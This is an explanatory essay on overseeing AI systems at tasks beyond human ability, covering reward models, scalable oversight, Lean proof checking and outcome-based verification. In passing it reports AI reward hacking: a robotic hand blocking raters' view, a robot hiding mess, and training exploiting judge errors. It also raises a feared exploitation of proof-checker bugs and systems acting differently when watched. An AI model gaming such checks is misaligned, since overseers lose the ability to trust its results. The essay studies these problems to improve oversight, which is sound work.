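# Overseeing AI on Tasks Where It Outperforms Humanity's Combined Efforts

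## What it means to outperform all of humanity at a task

People who build AI systems have to judge what those systems produce in order to train them, correct them, or decide whether to rely on them. This is called oversight. It is fairly easy while the judge can do the task better than the system, or can at least tell a good result from a bad one. It gets harder as systems improve, and at some tasks, such as chess, the best systems passed the best people years ago.

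In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024), who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, notes that "super-human" is vague. A system might be better at a task than the average person, the average expert, any single person, or all of humanity combined. The last case is the hardest, and Burden writes that no existing way of judging such a system's output is entirely satisfactory.

The choice of meaning decides who is left to do the judging. CheXNet, a program from 2017, detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to *Superhuman isn't well specified*, a forum post about the ambiguity of the word, it did better than three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison. That puts it ahead of at least 99 percent of people, since hardly anyone is a radiologist, and still the fourth radiologist could mark its work. In chess nobody is in that radiologist's position. The same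 post gives a rating of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best one and 3700 for the best programs. By the standard rating formula, a gap of 863 points leaves the weaker side with an expected score of about 0.7 percent. (People and programs earn their ratings against different opponents, so this is only a rough guide.)

Outperforming every individual is a weaker achievement than outperforming everyone together. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the Levels of AGI scale, on which only systems that outperform 100 percent of people, compared one at a time, count as "superhuman". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) instead compare the system with the best that a large, well-coordinated collective could achieve, whether through its most able member or through a team of whatever size works best. From here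 on, "superhuman" without qualification means better than such a collective at one task.

### Producing an answer and checking it

Burden explains the collective case by saying that no human can accurately verify a solution, or that verifying one takes too many resources. But outperforming people means producing better answers, and people can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced. No person plays Go as well as the best programs, yet anyone who knows the rules can look at the final board and work out who won. Burden concedes this for Go and for Atari games, which keep score automatically.

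Oversight can also fail on tasks that people can do themselves. People can summarise a passage without much trouble, yet *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Superhuman skill is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for oversight to fail. The hard case is one where people can neither produce the answer nor check it.

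Burden's remark about expense applies to a milder situation, in which a check exists but people cannot afford to run it on every output. Suppose a team can check only 300 of a million outputs, picks them at random, and finds no errors. If 1 percent or more of the million were wrong, the sample would contain no errors less than 5 percent of the time, so the team has decent grounds to put the error rate below 1 percent. This does not rule out rare disasters, and it assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is looking. It also requires someone who can tell whether each of the 300 outputs is correct, and if nobody can, a larger budget for checking would not help.

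Checking also comes in degrees. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which existing tests no longer measure progress in the best language models. It lists several separate possible causes: people may be unable to write hard enough questions, confirm a reference answer, evaluate an answer as a whole, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. Someone who cannot certify a fifty-page proof may still be able to judge whether one step follows from the previous one, once a critic points to it. A confirmed error shows that the proof as written is wrong, but if critics find no error, that falls well short of showing that the proof is correct.

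### Hard cases for the definition

An AI system can only be "better than all people combined" at a task within a time limit. With unlimited time and enough paper, people could do anything the system does by carrying out its program's instructions by hand. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* includes time in its definition of a "(t,n)-AGI", a system that beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Ngo has most cognitive tasks in mind, but the definition works just as well for a single task.) Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Genewein and colleagues instead use tens of thousands of expert-level people, roughly an entire specialised research field, working on one problem for ten years.

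Nobody can run either comparison, so a claim that a system is superhuman in the full sense is partly a guess about what people would have managed. The evidence for it is indirect, such as a very large rating gap or a solution to a problem that a whole field had worked on for decades without solving.

Computers complicate the comparison, because people with better tools do better. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match a superintelligent AI at anything by building one and giving it the task. They therefore allow the human team only the technology of 2010. They also consider a stricter definition, under which a system qualifies once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies a similar test to single tasks and calls a system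 "efficient" if human advice adds nothing to its competence. The entry places chess programs at about this level in 2016, when teams of a person and a program were starting to lose to programs alone, though this claim still needed a source.

The 2010 rule makes sense for the human team in that comparison but not for a judge, who can use any tool that people have reason to trust, as long as that reason doesn't come from the system being judged. The clearest example is a proof checker, which confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. Marro and colleagues caution that such tools only help people who understand how the tools behave and can make sure they have given them the right input.

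When a system is merely faster than people, the problem is mostly the amount of work needed to check its output. Arbital's example is arithmetic, where a computer can be billions of times faster than a person but only does calculations a person could also do. People can check any one of its answers, so they can oversee it by checking a sample. Speed leads to the harder problem when a single output would take longer to check than anyone has, such as a program that would take a team a century to read.

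Some systems are superhuman at one task and poor at the rest. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, not competent at anything else. Burden's claim is about individual tasks, so it can apply to a narrow system. Performance can also be uneven within a task. Burden imagines the chess computer Deep Blue defeating a world champion and losing to an amateur, and Arbital points out that a program can shock human masters with the strength of its play while still making some moves that they can see are wrong. A program can therefore be superhuman at chess on average, over many positions, and a person may still be able to correct its move in a particular position.

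### Ground truth and the need for a signal

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. For example, a chess position is won, drawn or lost with best play even if no player or program can determine which. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely to mean the answer key they use to grade a system, which does little harm on easy tasks.

Errors in an answer key do real harm once the system may be better than the people who wrote the key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes this point about tasks such as image classification, where researchers treat the pooled labels of human annotators as the truth even though annotators make mistakes. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong. A program that gets all 1,000 right will score 95 percent against the panel's key, while a program that reproduces the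 panel's labels, mistakes included, will score 100 percent. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found this and other faults in the tests behind claims of superhuman language ability, and concluded that the evidence at the time supported neither those claims nor their opposite.

Training and evaluation both need a signal that separates right outputs from wrong ones. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that outputs with high scores become more likely. If wrong answers score as well as right ones, training doesn't favour the right ones, and if persuasive wrong answers score higher, training makes them more common. In evaluation, people use the same sort of score to decide whether to rely on the model.

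Some fields have a reliable signal of whether an AI has succeeded. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives two examples. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go purely by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who has won. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, using the proof checker Lean to test its attempted proofs. Most questions in science, strategy, law and medicine have no such signal.

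### Training on human ratings

When no rule supplies the signal, developers usually get it from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised the method now in general use. One of its tasks was to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define in code. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the clip they preferred in each pair. Rating everything the robot did would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model scored the robot's behaviour, and the robot's control program learned to earn high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

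The reward model gives each clip a total score, r. Its predicted chance that a rater will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

so only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring clip 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 predicts 95 percent. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

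Nothing in the formula refers to ground truth. If 70 percent of raters prefer a fluent proof with a hidden error to a clumsy but correct one, the best fit scores the flawed proof about 0.85 higher, and collecting ten times as many ratings only makes that estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Its raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same as reaching it.

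Developers now also use language models as judges, with criteria that people write. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this applies human standards to more cases while the standards still come from people, and that flaws in the learned judge matter more as developers rely on it more.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising an AI when there is too little time to evaluate all its work thoroughly. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible,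 which a robot can pass by pushing the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and having the robot learn when the quick ones are a good guide. All of this assumes that the thorough evaluations are reliable.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to the supervisor's ability. It describes the problem as how to supervise systems, through labels, reward signals or critiques, when they may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Even a careful user with plenty of time may then be unable to help. Both concerns persist in the literature, and researchers also use "scalable oversight" for the methods meant to solve the problem.

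Burden names two lines of work under this heading, consistency checks and "sandwiching". Consistency checks miss errors that a system makes consistently. Sandwiching tests oversight methods on tasks where experts know the answer. Practice lags behind research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

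### Four example tasks

How much of the problem remains depends heavily on the task. In chess, for example, a program can evaluate a position by estimating which side is ahead and by how much. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this task as a test case because people cannot reliably judge the evaluations of a program so much stronger than they are. Each position has a true value, but people cannot determine it by looking at the board. They can play the game out and see who wins, but the result also depends on how well both sides play from there.

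Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems solved an open problem in 2026 by proving that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Such a proof may be far beyond what its readers could have found, but a proof checker can confirm a formal version of it.

It is easy to give a probability for a distant event but hard to give a good one. Suppose a system gives a 30 percent chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100. People in 2100 will know whether it did, but either outcome is compatible with 30 percent. A large set of forecasts would show whether events the system rates at 30 percent happen about three times in ten. For events this distant, however, those results will come long after the people who needed the forecast have had to act.

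A proposal for AI safety research, such as a plan for detecting deception in a language model, is even harder to evaluate. Carrying it out may take years, and a good idea can fail if it is executed badly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) evaluates research proposals in four fields without waiting for their results. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature as it stood in 2025. The benchmark scores them by how closely they match papers published in the same fields in 2026, and experts also reviewed proposals without knowing where they came from. The experts gave the lowest scores to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. For current models, this is probably because those ideas were weak. But a superhuman proposal might also resemble nothing that people had published. It would then score badly on the match with later papers, and the experts would have to recognise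 the value of an idea that their whole field had missed.

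## Results that people can check though they could not produce them

No quick test settles what a research proposal is worth, but many other results can be checked quickly. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching by hand, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms them. This difference in difficulty is called the gap between producing and checking. Where the gap is wide, people can oversee a system that is far better than they are, since they only have to check its answers.

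How much easier a result is to check than to produce can depend on the answer. To refute a claim about every object of some kind, an AI system only has to find one exception, and people only have to check that exception. If the claim is true, the system has to supply a proof that covers every case.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* names three further conditions for a check that developers use in training: its verdicts follow the truth, it takes much less work than producing an answer, and it keeps working when a system is trained to pass it. In a small experiment, the researchers looked for a short program that reproduced eight pairs of inputs and outputs. They generated many candidates and kept the one that a judge scored highest. When the judge ran the candidates, the winner got 8 percent of the pairs right on average with one candidate and 83 percent with 2,048. The researchers then used a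 learned judge that scored candidates only on superficial features, such as how often each operation appeared. Its winners did best with about 512 candidates and got only 10 percent right with 2,048, although the judge's scores kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, the learned judge's winners stopped improving but did not get worse. Searching through more candidates can select for the mistakes of an approximate judge, a risk that an exact check avoids.

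### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture shows how wide the gap between checking a result and producing it can be. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is a single number that combines the rates at which each output changes with each input. If it isn't zero, the map is invertible near that point, meaning that different inputs close to the point give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the whole map is invertible and its inverse is also a polynomial map. No two inputs would then give the same output, however far apart they were.

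On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The map sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

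F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Two facts make this a counterexample. One is that different inputs give the same output. If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, every term vanishes except the z in F₁, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

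F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map is not invertible. (A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives the same output too.)

The other fact is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Where x = 0, the calculation takes one line. The rates of change of the three outputs are (7y³ + 3yz, 8y, 1), (12y² + 3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2. For other values of x the expansion is longer, but every term containing x, y or z cancels. Algebra software confirms this in a moment.

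Finding the map was much harder. Its outputs are polynomials of degree up to seven, so their rates of change have degree up to six and the determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 equations and compares them with the 120 coefficients of a single polynomial. On either count, the equations far outnumber the coefficients.) Tao concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the example.

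People could check the formula without trusting Claude Fable or Alpöge or knowing how they had arrived at it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others published Lean versions on the day of the announcement.

An explanation of why the map works came afterwards. In Tao's account, the construction is based on multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, just as three inputs give the same output above. As long as L and Q have no root in common, it stays clear which root belongs to L when the polynomials change slightly, so the map is locally invertible. The last step reduces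 the construction to three dimensions. Tao relies on a calculation for this step and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works. People could be certain that the conjecture was false before anyone had explained the example this well.

### What a proof checker confirms

Few results can be checked with a page of arithmetic. To check the rest, mathematicians have to follow a proof, and errors are easy to miss in a long one. A proof checker is software that does this checking for them.

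The principle is about a century old. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements ending in the theorem. Each statement must be either an axiom or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "if A, then B". With patience, a person can check the list without understanding why the theorem is true, because even a simple program can apply the rule for each line.

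Lean uses a different logical foundation, called type theory, but it also reduces a proof to small steps that a program can check. In practice the process goes as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, along with any definitions it needs. Many of these are already in Mathlib, a shared library which, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
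2. Someone else, or an AI system, writes the proof. It can cite any theorem in the library.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. A single invalid step is enough for the kernel to reject the proof.
4. Lean lists the axioms on which the theorem depends. The list would expose an author who had left a gap in the proof or added a convenient assumption.

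A proof checker is very useful for overseeing a superhuman system because its result does not depend on how clever or honest the proof's author is. The main obstacle used to be the effort of translating proofs into formal language. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

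Still, a claim that Lean has checked a proof doesn't guarantee that the intended theorem has been proved. In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove that exact statement? And does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

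Software can mostly handle the last three, but the first needs a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it. A misstatement that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If an error in a definition makes the theorem apply to nothing, an AI system can prove it in one line, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

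For some theorems, even reading the statement is a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Around 5,600 lines of its code contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and he thinks the proof's existence is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Most accidental errors would make a theorem false and so unprovable, but the proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

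Sometimes the code doesn't address the paper's main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the attached code could easily have assumed so.

### Two proofs about Navier–Stokes

For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

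OpenAI's theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem permits such a force, so this was a solution to the problem as posed. But someone who heard only that a computer had checked a proof of blow-up might well have assumed that no force was involved. That case remained open until 20 November, when Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any force, having made heavy use of AI. Their theorem is stronger because a force of zero counts as a smooth force, while a proof that relies on pushing the fluid doesn't show what happens without a push. The formal statements of the two theorems differ in one condition. Lean would accept a correct proof of either, so a person has to read that condition to know which theorem has been proved.

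A formal proof can also differ from the written paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the code needs m + 5, because it reaches the bound by a slightly different calculation. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound with a different argument. They argue that the Lean check supports the theorem but leaves the paper's own argument unchecked, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

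In one school-level example, a chatbot was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and Lean accepted the code, but the submitted argument was still wrong. This does not matter to a judge who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it matters a great deal to anyone who plans to reuse the written argument or learn from it.

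### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he worked on with Claude, was also released on 20 November 2026. He published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long, with no written argument to compare with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

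The statement, by contrast, is short. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes, and the hypothesis is about where it equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. Mathlib already contained the formal statement. In words, it is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Specialists had examined this definition long before there was a proof, which is a good safeguard against someone altering the statement to fit a proof.

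The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. The communities relied on the Mathlib statement and had reports from dozens of people who had compiled the code. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. They ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

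Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day, and Sutherland (2026) logged the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Alpöge also announced a proof of the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland specifies that this covers one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, though mathematicians sometimes use the same name for broader claims.

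Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI system might exploit a bug to pass off a false theorem as proved, although Breitner had seen no AI agent attempt this without being asked to. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another that different people wrote in a different programming language. Breitner also built a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. With that checker available, people are most likely to be misled about a Lean-checked result by misreading what it states.

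### Checking by experts

Mathematicians checked surprising results by reading the proofs before formal proofs were easy to produce, and they still do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, which eventually exceeds the growth he expected.

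*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI had sent it to them privately, and they wrote a 19-page companion paper. Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Mathematicians can explain an idea and improve on it, which a proof checker can't do. But they can check a proof this way only if it is short enough to read and close enough to what they already know.

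Length alone can make a result hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also set out to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months and had not finished. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

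Experts have a different use in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are Lean-checked. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially.

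A proof checker can confirm that theorem, but people who run banks or governments want to know whether their encryption is still safe. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It based its finding about today's standards on a comparison of the theorem with the systems in use. Its forecast about future attacks has no formal proof behind it, and it comes from experts whom an AI system has just surprised in their own field.

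### What a checked proof leaves open

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a more basic doubt in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes Lean-checked results, but thinks that accepting one without studying it is essentially an appeal to authority. He has a point, since hardly anyone who accepts the Riemann proof has examined a line of it. But this authority is unusual because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and a sceptic can write a new checker from scratch. Neither is possible when the authority is an AI system's own assurance.

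Friedman's complaint is stronger when it is about understanding. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the three results announced on 20 November in order of how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, came first, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof and then the Riemann proof. All three have Lean versions, so the order reflects only how much of each argument people could follow.

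Buckmaster could explain key ideas from his earlier work with Alpöge, on fluids with an outside force, over the phone. Tao (2026) then summarised the strategy in a paragraph: add small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, let the flow amplify them until they take over, and repeat. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the Riemann proof may take years to reach that stage.

The lack of understanding already affects how researchers work. Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that mathematicians had begun to use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to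 write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but they limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public with the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, against about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

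The committee would still need these rules if a proof checker could show which theorems are true, because it also has to decide which ones deserve other people's time. An author who can explain a result at least helps others begin to understand it. The video tests the author's understanding imperfectly, since an AI system can also write a good script.

Whether a theorem has consequences outside mathematics is a separate question. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate. Engineers know from experience where their simulations work and where they fail. A theorem about ideal equations applies to the real world only if the equations describe it well enough, and Lean cannot check whether they do. Similarly, a formal proof that software is safe holds only for the machine and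 environment described in the proof, and somebody has to find out whether that description is accurate.

### Waiting for the outcome

People can often check a claim about the world by waiting to see what happens. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. In a typical trial of this type, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, then see which group does better. They do not need to know how the AI system arrived at the molecule, or whether any chemist would have thought of it. If the patients who received the drug do clearly better, it works, at least for patients like them.

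Forecasts that come due offer a similar check, and a scoring rule can turn the results into a training signal. Suppose a system gives an event the probability p. One common rule, the Brier score, charges it (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event's real chance is q, the expected charge is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the system does best by setting p equal to q. The people who run the scoring only have to record what happened, without estimating q themselves.

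It takes many forecasts, however, to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose one system always gives a 30 percent chance, and another always gives 40 percent, to events that each have a 30 percent chance of happening. The better system's squared error is lower by 0.01 per question on average, but luck moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The better system therefore needs roughly 340 independent questions before its lead is twice the statistical noise. A system that forecasts next week's events can build up such a record quickly, but its accuracy may not carry over to events decades away.

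The most obvious limit is that trials are slow. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, as Insilico reported in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). AI systems can suggest drugs far faster than hospitals can test them. Trials are also expensive and take up patients' time, so most suggestions will never reach one, and people need some other way to choose which ones to test.

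*Proof-Carrying Cognition* proposes training AI on the predictions of a learned judge when real outcomes are scarce. The judge predicts how claims will turn out, and developers correct it whenever real outcomes arrive. In one experiment, the researchers trained a language model to write code using scores from a judge that was never updated. The scores rose while the code's actual performance fell by 90 percent. When the researchers kept updating the judge with real results for a tenth of the data, actual performance ended up about six times as high as with the fixed judge. This is encouraging, but running a program gives a result almost immediately. A judge of drugs or policies would go years between corrections, and training could exploit its mistakes in that time.

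Outcomes can also come too late to prevent harm. A drug trial can hurt patients, so doctors begin with small groups and stop early if things go badly. Some decisions cannot be tested on a small scale first. If an AI system recommends the wrong way to contain a more powerful AI system, following the recommendation may lead to an irreversible disaster.

People also learn from an outcome only what they measure. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such death. A two-year trial of any size will miss a harm that appears after ten years. Developers train AI systems on measurements of reality, and a system can improve the measurement without improving the thing measured, as the robotic hand did when it learned to block the camera's view. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that reality is the one source of reward that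 a system cannot game, which is true of reality itself but not of these measurements.

Judging a result can also require knowing what would have happened otherwise. A drug trial estimates this with a comparison group. A government that follows an AI system's economic plan cannot observe how the same country would have done without it, so even a good outcome leaves doubt about whether the plan helped.

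### Which of the four tasks keep a check

Of the four example tasks, the proof about fluid flow can be checked most reliably, provided that someone reads its statement. Chess can be checked in part. Computers have worked out the true result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, but nobody can confirm a program's evaluation of a crowded board. The sea level forecast can be checked only after most of the decisions that depend on it have been made. The safety proposal is the hardest to check. Researchers can test a plan for detecting deception on models they have trained to deceive, but success in that test wouldn't tell them whether the plan would catch a system that had learned to deceive on its own and was better at hiding it.

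## The argument that no method is enough when no check survives

A general argument against oversight applies most strongly to tasks like the safety proposal. It has four premises, which different researchers have defended separately:

1. To oversee a system through its outputs, people need a signal that separates right outputs from wrong ones.
2. On the task in question, no group of people can supply that signal.
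3. Signals computed only from AI outputs can look the same whether those outputs are right or wrong.
4. Good behaviour on tasks that people can check does not settle how a system behaves on tasks that they cannot check.

So none of these signals can certify an output on that task. Certifying an output means ruling out that it is wrong, given everything the overseers have observed. The argument leaves out evidence from the system's internal computation, which may differ between right and wrong answers even when the outputs look alike, and from the eventual outcome, if people can wait for it.

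### Oversight without certainty

Oversight needs some signal of correctness, and watching the system more closely doesn't provide one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that when an agent is more competent than its verifier, even a perfect view of what the agent did doesn't show whether it is right.

But a signal can be useful without being perfect. Doctors and courts routinely act without certainty, and overseers could too if they knew the chance of error was small.

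Some checks come with such a guarantee. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Recomputing C the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications. A much faster test picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether this equals C times r. A correct C always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time, whatever the mistake, as long as the system can't predict r. Each test takes about three million steps, and a wrong answer has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a similar approach for a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer, in which acceptance depends only on checks that each have a bounded chance of passing a false claim.

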